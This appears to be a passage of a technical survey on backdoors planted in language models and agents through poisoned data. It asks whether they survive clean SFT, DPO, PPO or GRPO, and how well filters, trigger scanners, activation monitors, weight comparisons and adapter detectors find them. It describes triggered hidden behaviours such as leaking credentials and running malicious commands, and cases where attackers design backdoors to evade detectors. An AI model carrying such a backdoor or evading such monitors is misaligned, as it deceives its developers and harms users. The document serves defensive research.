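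The paper doesn't test whether DPO backdoors outlast SFT backdoors under clean training, though it describes a DPO backdoor as more robust to this filter. In the second row, the DPO backdoor skipped any clean stage and passed directly to a reward model that favoured it. A proper test would follow poisoned DPO with clean PPO, and the paper reports no such run. Either way, a developer whose last stage is DPO has no later training to remove a backdoor planted by her preference data.

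### Deactivated or erased

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Further training might therefore reactivate the backdoor.

Their main evidence is that the attack success rate is near zero after clean preference training but rises sharply when the preference data is poisoned. These figures come from separate training runs that began with the same poisoned SFT model. In the run where the attack succeeded, no clean stage preceded the poisoned preference training, so there was no dormant backdoor to reactivate. The poisoned preference data may simply have preserved a backdoor that clean data would have erased.

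Only the run in the first row of the three-stage table, where clean DPO came between the two poisoned stages, tested revival. The backdoor did not return, which suggests that clean DPO had erased it, but it may only have been dormant. If clean DPO had reduced compliance with triggered requests to one in 10,000, PPO would probably never have sampled a harmful answer to reward, and so would not have revived the backdoor.

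A better test would measure how quickly the model relearns the backdoor. The researchers could take two models that had completed the same clean DPO, only one of which had earlier received SFT poison, and fine-tune both on a few poisoned examples with the old trigger. If the previously poisoned model learned the backdoor from fewer examples, something from the poisoning must have remained in its weights. If both models learned at the same speed, it would be more accurate to say that the clean DPO had erased the backdoor.

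In one sense, the backdoor remained after PPO. The team trained the language model with LoRA, so anyone who detached the adapter would get the poisoned SFT model back, as with the clean adapters described earlier. This wouldn't apply to their DPO runs, which updated all the weights.

Huang and colleagues trained models to announce a trigger and refuse the malicious action. When they checked three of these models, all three still announced the trigger every time. Since the training explicitly taught this, the result shows only that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it.

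Their analysis of a model's internals is more relevant. It used the J-lens, which estimates the words that each layer of the network is pushing the model toward. After training had removed a money-transfer backdoor, the agent behaved properly when it met the original trigger, but words associated with the backdoor still ranked among the ten strongest candidates at some intermediate layers. This illustration covers only one model and would be more convincing with a comparison to a model that never had the backdoor. It also involved fine-tuning on new examples rather than preference training.

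The clearest case of a dormant backdoor is still the one in the previous section that came back after pirate training had suppressed it. That case shows that training can deactivate a backdoor without removing it, but Sanderson and colleagues haven't shown that this happened in their models.

### The match between clean data and the attack

All the backdoors in these experiments made the model comply with harmful requests, and the clean preference data taught it to avoid harm, so the second stage trained almost directly against the behavior planted in the first. The same data would do much less to counteract a backdoor that inserted a flaw into code or praised a particular product.

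HH-RLHF also has a part in which people judged helpfulness. Running clean DPO on that part alone would have shown whether preference training removes the backdoor in general or only when the data concerns the behaviour under attack. The help-desk developer might well train on helpfulness preferences, because she wants useful answers about her company's products.

Evidence from SFT suggests that the match matters. Besides the GPT-3.5 test described earlier, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia 6.9B on clean examples aimed at the backdoor's behaviour. After 250 updates with eight examples each, the ASR was close to zero, whether or not the model had first had ordinary instruction tuning. Clean DPO had no such effect on Hu and colleagues' terminal agents, which had been backdoored in pretraining.

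But training on suitable data doesn't always remove a backdoor. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor also concerned harmful requests, and after safety training it still worked on most of those that contained the trigger. Their attacker altered the weights directly, whereas Sanderson and colleagues' attacker only contributed text. The results from Sanderson and colleagues are therefore most reliable for ordinary poisoned examples, and they don't extend to attackers who design a backdoor to survive later training.

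Clean reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks has left SFT backdoors almost intact. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two Qwen3.5 coding agents, then trained the agents with GRPO, using a program to check whether they had completed each task. The ASR below is the share of triggered trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's command.

| Model | After poisoned SFT | Midway through GRPO | End of GRPO |
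|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 94.8% | 95.5% (6 steps) | 96.2% (12 steps) |
| 9B | 84.1% | 82.2% (12 steps) | 83.8% (22 steps) |

This agrees with the GRPO results for other agents in the previous sections, but the training was very short. The 4B model trained for 12 steps and the 9B model for 22, with eight tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, for totals of 768 and 1,408 attempts. Syros and colleagues infer that post-training on benign behaviour is not an effective defence, but so few steps on one kind of task can't support such a broad conclusion. They also ran both stages as the attacker and chose the GRPO settings to repair the agent's performance, so these figures don't measure survival in the strict sense. A developer who picked her own tasks, learning rate and length of training could get a different result.

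PPO and DPO removed backdoors in these experiments and GRPO preserved them, but the results can't show that the algorithm made the difference, because the data changed too. The PPO runs used harmful requests and rewarded harmless answers, while the GRPO runs used programming tasks and rewarded working code. Running PPO and GRPO on the same poisoned model, with the same prompts and reward, would isolate the effect of the algorithm.

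Sanderson and colleagues tested no model larger than eight billion parameters, so the effect of model size also remains an open question. They used one trigger sentence for all the single-attacker experiments and report no repeated runs. The gap between an ASR above 90% and one near zero is far too large to be sampling noise in the test, but the intermediate figures, such as the 60.8%, could shift considerably with another training seed.

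## What theory predicts about survival

Zhan and colleagues worked out how a single update on clean data changes a backdoor, even when that data lacks the trigger, then tested the idea on variants of a software agent.

### The effect of one clean update

The analysis starts from the backdoor loss, $L_{\text{bd}}$. This is the average of $-\log p$ over triggered inputs, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the attacker's response. The loss is near zero for a strong backdoor and rises as the backdoor weakens.

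The gradient of a loss lists, for every weight, how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers a loss by moving the weights against its gradient. After a clean step of size $\eta$, the backdoor loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}} \approx -\eta\; G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}},$$

where $G_{\text{bd}}$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss and $G_{\text{cl}}$ that of the clean loss. The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, a step that improves the model on clean data also weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the same step strengthens the backdoor. If it is near zero, perhaps because the two behaviours depend on different weights, the backdoor stays as it was. The help-desk developer's clean conversations could do any of these.

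Small changes in loss can add up over many training steps. Suppose the loss on a triggered prompt starts at 0.1, so the probability of the hidden response is $e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$, and each training step on clean data raises the loss by 0.0005. After 3,000 steps, the loss is 1.6 and the probability is $e^{-1.6}\approx 0.20$.

The numbers are invented, and the constant rise is unrealistic. Zhan and colleagues' measurements imply starting losses below 0.0001 in all three models. When a model gives a response such a high probability, the gradient of the backdoor loss is also tiny, so the first clean steps hardly change the loss. It may be more realistic to assume that each step lowers the log-odds of the hidden response by a fixed amount. A loss of 0.00002 corresponds to log-odds of about 10.8. If each step lowers them by 0.004, the model still gives the hidden response 99% of the time after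 1,500 steps, but only 23% of the time after 3,000. A tester who checked after 1,500 steps would wrongly conclude that clean training was having no effect.

The formula may also explain why repeating the same clean recordings eventually stopped weakening the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, while new recordings weakened it further. Once a model predicts its training data well, the clean gradient shrinks, and so does the inner product. New recordings probably produce a larger gradient.

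The approximation holds only for a small step from the current weights, and both gradients change during training. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as AdamW, which Zhan and colleagues used to plant the backdoor, rescale the step for each weight separately, and this can reverse the predicted direction.

### How Zhan and colleagues tested it

The theory uses two properties of a model, both measured before clean training. Strength is minus the natural logarithm of the backdoor loss, so each one-point increase means the loss is about 2.7 times smaller. Compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient, and a negative value predicts that clean training will erode the backdoor.

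Compatibility was negative in all three ordinary backdoored models, between −0.135 and −0.079, and clean SFT did erode all three backdoors. The 7B model kept the most of its backdoor. It had both the greatest strength and the least negative compatibility, so this comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

To separate the effects of backdoor strength and compatibility, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model and put each through the same clean SFT in at least two runs. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, survival ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility but sometimes fell.

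This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of unrelated models, because the researchers changed the weights directly. But a change intended to affect one property can affect others, and they say they separated the two only approximately and haven't settled how much each contributes. They also ran these tests on the looser data split described earlier. The variants they used to test compatibility had strengths of 12.8 to 14.8, well above the 9.5 to 10.9 of the ordinary backdoors, so that test is weaker evidence about the kind of backdoor that simple poisoning produces.

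The three Pythia backdoors that Souly and colleagues followed through clean training provide some independent support. Log-odds of 6 and 11 both give an attack success rate (ASR) above 99%, so backdoors with similar ASRs can differ in strength, which could partly explain why these three faded at different speeds. But two of the curves crossed, and if strength were the only difference, the backdoor that started out weaker would have stayed weaker. A difference in compatibility is one possible explanation, though nobody measured it there.

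### Why reinforcement learning might preserve a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can't directly correct hidden behaviour that its training prompts never trigger. This doesn't fully explain why GRPO left backdoors in place, because SFT on clean data, which also had no triggers, removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' agents.

Part of the difference may be due to the amount of training. Zhan and colleagues ran SFT for 3,000 updates and GRPO for 150 steps, with a GRPO learning rate at most a hundredth of the SFT rate. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a rough estimate of how far each stage could move the weights, and by that estimate SFT could move them about 2,000 times as far. A GRPO step can contain several updates, which would narrow the gap. We can learn little about reinforcement learning in general from a backdoor that hardly changes over so few steps at such a low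 learning rate. However, Hu and colleagues used a GRPO learning rate 40 times higher than Zhan and colleagues' and made ten passes over their tasks, and the stronger of their two backdoors still hardly changed.

A model that learns from its own responses may also stay closer to its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO, without any KL penalty, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO model had forgotten much less of its earlier abilities. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task.

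Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 40% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. The smallest change that makes every answer correct keeps A and B in the same proportion, at 80% and 20%, with a KL divergence of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ from the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward finds this closest solution. SFT on a teacher who always writes in style B would instead push the model to 100% B, at a divergence of $\log 10\approx 2.30$.

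To check that GRPO forgot less because it trains on the model's own responses, they also tested a method that samples from the model and trains only on its correct answers. This method caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that learned from both good and bad answers behaved more like SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that SFT causes much less forgetting if the model generates fresh training responses at every epoch.

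A backdoor is presumably also something the model learned earlier, so the same account would predict that it survives reinforcement learning better than it survives SFT. But neither paper tested a backdoor, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts older knowledge. Researchers could test the prediction by fine-tuning two copies of a backdoored agent to the same task performance, one on a teacher's recordings and the other on its own successful attempts.

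### What the KL penalty can and can't do

The KL penalty protects a backdoor that the reference model contains, but a large enough difference in reward can still win. The exact solution used earlier for poisoned reward models also covers removal. With only two possible responses to a triggered prompt, one hidden and one safe,

$$\frac{p_{\text{hidden}}}{p_{\text{safe}}}=\frac{q_{\text{hidden}}}{q_{\text{safe}}}\;e^{-d}.$$

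As before, $q$ refers to the reference model and $p$ to the model after ideal training. The term $d$ is the reward disadvantage of the hidden response divided by the penalty weight $\beta$, which puts it in the same units as the KL divergence. If the reference model gives the hidden response 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) and $d$ is 5, the new odds are $9\times e^{-5}\approx 0.061$, so the trained model gives the hidden response about 6% of the time.

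A stronger backdoor withstands the same disadvantage better. If the reference model gives the hidden response 99.99% of the time, ideal training lowers that only to 98.5%. If leaks don't affect the reward, as in Boisvert and colleagues' GRPO runs, $d$ is zero and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

GRPO also needs the responses in a group to earn different rewards. If the model gave the hidden response 90% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight would contain only that response, and at 99.99% nearly all would.

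These predictions hold only if the reward model scores triggered text, or if training on ordinary prompts generalises to it. The objective is an average over the training prompts, so if none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor doesn't lower the reward. The penalty doesn't cover triggered prompts either, because it compares the two models on the same training prompts. The objective then places no direct constraint on the backdoor, and its survival depends on how training on ordinary prompts generalises to triggered ones.

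In Sanderson and colleagues' clean PPO runs, the lesson evidently did generalise to triggered prompts, since the backdoor disappeared even though training included none. Their triggered requests differed from ordinary harmful requests by a single everyday sentence, which may have helped. They also used a KL penalty weight of 0.3, compared with 0.02 in Hu and colleagues' GRPO stage and 0.001 in Zhan and colleagues', where the backdoors persisted. The reward scales differ, so the weights aren't strictly comparable, but these results give no reason to think that the KL penalty preserved the agents' backdoors.

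### Overlap between the clean data and the hidden behaviour

The results so far suggest that clean training removes a backdoor to the extent that it trains on the behaviour the backdoor changes. This is an inference from comparing experiments, none of which was designed to test it, but it fits the gradient analysis. The gradients for a refusal and a harmful answer to nearly the same request should conflict strongly, because they train the model toward opposite behaviours. A refusal and a terminal command are less related, so their gradients should conflict less.

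The table sets this explanation against the experiments described so far.

| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Clean training | Outcome | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful answers | DPO or PPO for harmlessness | Removed | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues, DPO | Malicious terminal command | Safety preferences | Unchanged | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Switching to German | Examples of the right language | Mostly removed, quickly | Yes |
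| Zhan and colleagues, SFT | Leaking credentials while coding | Coding tasks | Mostly removed | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers, gibberish or repeated prompts | Helpful and safe chat | Only harmful answers disappeared | Partly |
| Zhan and colleagues, GRPO | Leaking credentials while coding | Coding tasks | Unchanged | No |
| Hu and colleagues, SFT and GRPO | Malicious terminal command | Terminal commands | Persisted | No |
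| Boisvert and colleagues, web agents | Leaking private data | Clean version of the same web tasks | Unchanged | No |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Harmful answers | Safe answers to harmful requests | More than half remained | No |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | Harmful answers | Harmless instructions only | Nearly removed | No |

Overlap does not guarantee removal, and the last row suggests that it isn't necessary either if the developer trains on 100,000 other examples.

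Differences in the amount of training could explain even the rows that fit. Sanderson and colleagues' DPO removed a backdoor and Hu and colleagues' DPO did not, as overlap would predict. But Sanderson and colleagues made roughly 2,700 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while Hu and colleagues made about 220 at 10⁻⁶. Steps multiplied by learning rate was about sixty times larger in the first case, so the second backdoor might have survived that little training on any data. The amount of training would also explain why Zhan and colleagues' backdoor shrank during SFT and not during GRPO.

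It doesn't explain why Hu and colleagues' stronger backdoor still worked after their SFT stage, which had plenty of both. About half of the main training mixture was terminal data, and the model went through the mixture five times, for some 11,000 updates. They suggest that poison can teach a model either a pattern of response or a belief about what a situation requires. Clean conversations can overwrite the pattern, but they may contain nothing that contradicts the belief. This is a conjecture, and they offer no way to measure which of the two a model has learned. The low success rate before SFT isn't a useful baseline, since SFT may have weakened the backdoor while making what remained visible.

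Overlap is also hard to define. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every coherent answer in the clean data was in a sense an example of not writing gibberish, yet the gibberish backdoor survived. Counting only coherent answers that follow a strange string would explain this result, but it would also mean that no clean data overlaps with any rare trigger. A usable definition would have to specify how similar the prompts and the responses must be.

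Finer-grained results are more encouraging. Some of Zhan and colleagues' variants gave the malicious response on 87% or 99% of ordinary inputs as well as on triggered ones. Clean SFT directly contradicted that behaviour, and the variants' ASR fell to zero within one pass over the data. These variants also had negative compatibility, and Zhan and colleagues caution that they can't separate the two effects. If overlap with ordinary inputs works by making the gradients conflict, the two should occur together.

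The other result comes from Hu and colleagues' GRPO stage, which used short terminal tasks. The test prompts for the rare-string trigger resembled these tasks more closely than the set-up requests for the file-path trigger did. During GRPO, the rare-string success rate fell by between 24% and 46% of its previous value, depending on model size. The file-path rate fell by at most 15%, and in the largest model it rose slightly. This difference would be expected if training weakens a trigger more when its prompts resemble the training tasks, but the rare-string rates were low to begin with and varied widely between runs.

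A decisive experiment would test two backdoors against two kinds of clean data. Researchers could plant a harmful-answer backdoor in one copy of a model and a malicious-command backdoor in another, and match them by backdoor loss, since two backdoors with an ASR of 100% can differ greatly in strength. They would then train each backdoored model separately on harmlessness data and on terminal tasks, with the same algorithm, learning rate and number of updates, and repeat every run with several random seeds. If overlap between the clean data and the backdoor matters, each dataset should remove mainly the backdoor that matches it. If only the amount of training matters, both datasets should weaken both backdoors about equally. If the malicious-command backdoor survived both datasets, the more likely explanation would be how the model had learned it.

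## What tests of data, weights and behaviour can find

The help-desk developer can't measure how much of an unknown backdoor has survived, because she doesn't know the trigger. She can still test her data before training and her model afterwards. Each test has a detection rate, the share of real attacks it flags, and a false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a test, because one that flags everything detects every attack.

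False positives are a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 checkpoints on a public site has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 checkpoints, it would flag 90 backdoored ones and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but few published tests include enough clean models to rule out a false-positive rate of 5%.

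### Filters for training data

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four guardrail models (language models that classify text as safe or unsafe) could detect the poisoned traces in their agent datasets. The table gives the results for contributed traces, in which the trigger looks harmless.

| Filter | WebArena, poisoned flagged | WebArena, clean flagged | τ-Bench, poisoned flagged | τ-Bench, clean flagged |
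|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard catches the most poison, but it flags a larger share of clean traces than of poisoned ones. It flags clean traces on τ-Bench because customers give their addresses and card numbers, which a shop assistant has to handle. If a developer used it to filter 4,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, it would remove about 2,070 clean examples and only 16 poisoned ones, raising the poisoned share of the data from 4.8% to 8.7%.

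The filters screen for harmful content, and these traces contain hardly any. The trigger is an ordinary phrase, and sending data to a web address may be a legitimate part of an agent's task. The action is malicious only because the user never asked for it, which a filter can't detect without checking the whole task. Searching the entire dataset for phrases that nearly always precede the same unusual action might work better than reading examples one at a time.

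Traces from a poisoned environment should be easier to catch, because they contain the attacker's instructions. AprielGuard did flag 69.3% of them on WebArena with no false positives, which is by far the best result in these tests. That would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and contributed traces had started to work at 225. On τ-Bench the highest detection rate was 20.8%, from GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which also flagged half of the clean data. The 158 poisoned examples it missed exceed the 100 that had given an ASR of 97%. (Those thresholds come from a different kind of trigger, so the comparison is approximate.)

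Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none of the environment poison. Boisvert and colleagues think the attacker's instructions manipulated the filters as well as the agents. That could be true, but both filters had caught less than 1% of the contributed traces, so manipulation could have lowered their detection rate only slightly.

A developer who has already seen her model generate a piece of harmful code can use it to search the training data for its source. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, a tool that does this. It summarises the code's unsafe logic, narrows the data to 500 candidate files and asks a language model to judge each one. In a pool of more than a million Python files, it missed fewer than 3% of the planted examples, and each case took about 47 seconds and cost about a third of a dollar. Removing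 the files it found brought the attack success rate close to zero.

Help Net Security cautions that the three coding flaws in the test, such as switching off certificate checks, are common in legitimate code, so a low false-positive rate is meaningful only if the clean files include enough examples of them. The tool also needs the fine-tuning data, which someone who downloaded a finished checkpoint usually doesn't have.

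### Searching for the trigger

Ordinary benchmark prompts don't contain the trigger, and a tester is unlikely to guess it. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ different three-token sequences, and many triggers are longer.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to narrow the search. In 2024 Rando and colleagues ran a competition to find backdoors in models trained with RLHF. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough recent attempt, a Microsoft scanner designed to work when the trigger and the attacker's aim are unknown.

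The scanner gets its candidates from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs, cuts them into short sequences and places each sequence before some harmless questions. A sequence looks suspicious if the model's answers become more predictable and move away from its usual ones. Another sign is that the model gives the sequence little attention while processing the question. The scanner then runs a final test of the ten most suspicious sequences on more questions.

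The main trial used 41 backdoored models that repeat a fixed hostile sentence when the prompt contains the trigger. The scanner identified 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In a second trial, it identified five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. It didn't always need the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

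These results are good, but narrower than they look. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. The researchers planted 39 of the 41 backdoors using the same trigger and response, varying only the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed. The 88% therefore measures how well the scanner works across different models, and gives little idea of how well it would work on different triggers.

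The scanner also depends somewhat on guessing the attacker's aim. To decide whether a candidate had changed the model's behaviour, the team used one measure for fixed responses and a code-checking tool for insecure code. Those two checks alone could miss a model that praises a particular product in varied words.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed-response backdoors. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's response. ICLScan tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, and it requires the tester to know the hidden behaviour.

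| Backdoored model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both earlier methods did worse here than in their own papers, which is a reason to expect that the new scanner will do worse too when others test it. The gap between the new scanner and BAIT is also uncertain, because BAIT's reported rates are possible with 7 and 13 models but not with 6 and 12. Its figures may include an extra model in each row.

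One outside test calls the scanner's premise into question. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting and outputs of 30 tokens, so it wasn't a full run of the scanner. The trigger was also a manner of writing rather than a fixed phrase, a kind that Bullwinkel and colleagues expect the scanner to miss. The paper's own method, which scores how differently two models process a text, made the one relevant output stand out. On two trojaned checkpoints from SPY Lab, Rando's research group, it ranked harmful requests as the most unusual inputs. A developer could learn from that ranking where to look, but not what the trigger is.

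Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It may also miss triggers that a publisher inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

### Steering and monitoring activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model toward a behaviour without changing the prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use steering vectors to infer the trigger of a known bad behaviour. They searched for a vector that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compared it with internal features they could interpret. If the vector resembled a feature for the year 2028, for example,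 the trigger might be that year.

The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Even a working version would be of limited use to the help-desk developer, because the tester has to know the hidden behaviour in advance and the trigger has to have a meaning. Qin and colleagues didn't try to recover triggers that were arbitrary strings.

Detecting a backdoor as it activates appears to be easier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers, trained on differences between activations, detected when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Some of these classifiers were trained on generic pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain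 the trigger.

Researchers had built those models for the purpose, and other backdoors may leave different traces. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless Latin trigger that switches the model's output from English to French. Through the middle and late layers, language classifiers still labelled the triggered input as English. A monitor that searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the switch until very late in the network.

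A monitor can also read an agent's actions instead of its activations. Boisvert and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to judge each action of their backdoored agents. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini flagged every malicious action and no harmless ones. On τ-Bench, it flagged none of the malicious actions and 89% of the harmless ones. The larger GPT-5 caught 29% and 23% of the attacks on the two benchmarks, respectively. Newer judges would probably do better, but a developer would have to test them on her own tasks, because success on one benchmark didn't carry over to the other.

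### Comparing weights

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, a way to plant a backdoor by directly editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while such an edit makes large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says reliable detection requires the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

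This comparison is much less useful against poisoned training data. Most of the backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples, which presumably changes the weights as widely as fine-tuning on clean data does. Any difference is suspicious in a checkpoint that is supposed to be an exact copy of a published model, and a file checksum will reveal it. But if the checkpoint is supposed to be a fine-tuned version, the developer already knows that the weights have changed.

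Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also claims that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports an objection from Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for such audits. The underlying paper, *Lazare, veni foras* by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, answers part of the objection. It reports that defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints without access to the original weights. The false-positive rate was 9.7%, so an organisation that screened 1,000 benign checkpoints would have about 97 false alarms to investigate.

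Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small study, supports him. Its method found a token of the trigger without running the model in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were small, GPT-2 medium and one with 360 million parameters. Against an attacker who knew the method, it succeeded in 0 out of 16 cases, and in the eight models with the simplest version of this countermeasure, the backdoor still worked every time. Other tests with reported results only for ordinary attackers may be just as easy to defeat.

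*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses both weights and activations. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions of change and checks whether the activations for a new input align with them unusually strongly. It first needs examples of normal inputs for calibration. When Boisvert and colleagues tried the method on their poisoned agents, it flagged 100% of the malicious tasks on both benchmarks, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones. They attribute the false alarms to the calibration data, which on τ-Bench came mostly from a general collection of tool calls, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. Better calibration data might fix this, but a developer can't always predict what her users will ask.

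### Screening adapters

Adapters are small enough that a site could screen thousands of them. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a detector that learns from the raw weights, and PADBench, a collection that now holds 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) instead uses a few summary statistics. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) uses an approach between these two.

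An adapter's update to a weight matrix, the product $BA$, has a set of singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. Pitzalis and colleagues expected a backdoor to concentrate in few directions, because it teaches a narrow rule. One of their statistics is the share of the strongest direction,

$$C=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

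Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give $C=0.8$, while 4, 3 and 3 give $C=0.4$. Z-PEFT computes 16 such numbers for each attention head (one of the parallel units within a layer) and feeds them to a simple classifier.

Z-PEFT reached an AUROC of 99.9% on familiar kinds of attack. Pitzalis and colleagues then trained the detectors on three attacks and tested them on a fourth, which is closer to what a real defender faces.

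| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Weight space Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 94.9% | 80.2% | 36.6% |
| RIPPLE | 92.6% | 82.2% | 44.5% |
| Changed syntax | 91.0% | 85.0% | 46.0% |
| Changed style | 98.9% | 88.4% | 60.2% |

On average, the summary statistics in the last column do no better than guessing. The researchers stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data, so it might have improved with more training. Z-PEFT trained in 31 minutes. It processed the test adapters in about 14 minutes, while PEFTGuard took 73.

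Z-PEFT had two clear failures. On one attack that makes models produce toxic answers, its AUROC was 63.5%. When the researchers trained it without examples of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, and then tested it on AdaLoRA adapters, its AUROC was 26%. That is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and means it mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

The paper gives no false-positive rate that a developer could use. To report accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues set the alarm threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which nobody would know in practice. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many backdoors when its false-positive rate is kept low. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 94% would catch only about 45% of the backdoors at a false-positive rate of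 1%. The researchers also note that they didn't test an attacker who shapes an adapter to look normal.

### Measures for each entry point

Since no test reliably finds an unknown backdoor, developers also need measures that work without finding one. The evidence for these measures varies.

| Entry point | Measure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | Pin exact versions and install from an internal mirror | Incidents: the hostile agent-framework and PyTorch Lightning releases |
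| Code in model repositories | Refuse remote code and keep libraries updated | Experiment: demonstrations of the flaws, with no known attack |
| Downloaded datasets and checkpoints | Accept only signed files from known publishers | Judgement |
| SFT and preference data | Take them from separate sources | Experiment: poisoning of both stages |
| Later training stages | Repeat the tests after every stage | Experiment: backdoors that grew or returned |
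| The deployed agent | Limit its permissions | Judgement |

A mirror, or internal store of approved packages, protects developers only if someone waits or checks before adding a new version. A mirror that updates automatically would copy a malicious release within hours.

Signatures are becoming more common. Microsoft plans to add them to its Foundry platform, along with checks of a model's origin and a list of trusted publishers, according to iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). Like PyPI's signed build records, a signature can reveal that a file was swapped, but it wouldn't help if the publisher had unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data before signing it.

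Using a different data source for each stage makes it less likely that both stages contain poison with the same trigger, the combination that defeated PPO in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. But the developer must then trust two unfamiliar sources instead of one. Separation makes most sense for a pipeline that ends in PPO, because under DPO poisoned preference data alone can be enough to compromise the model.

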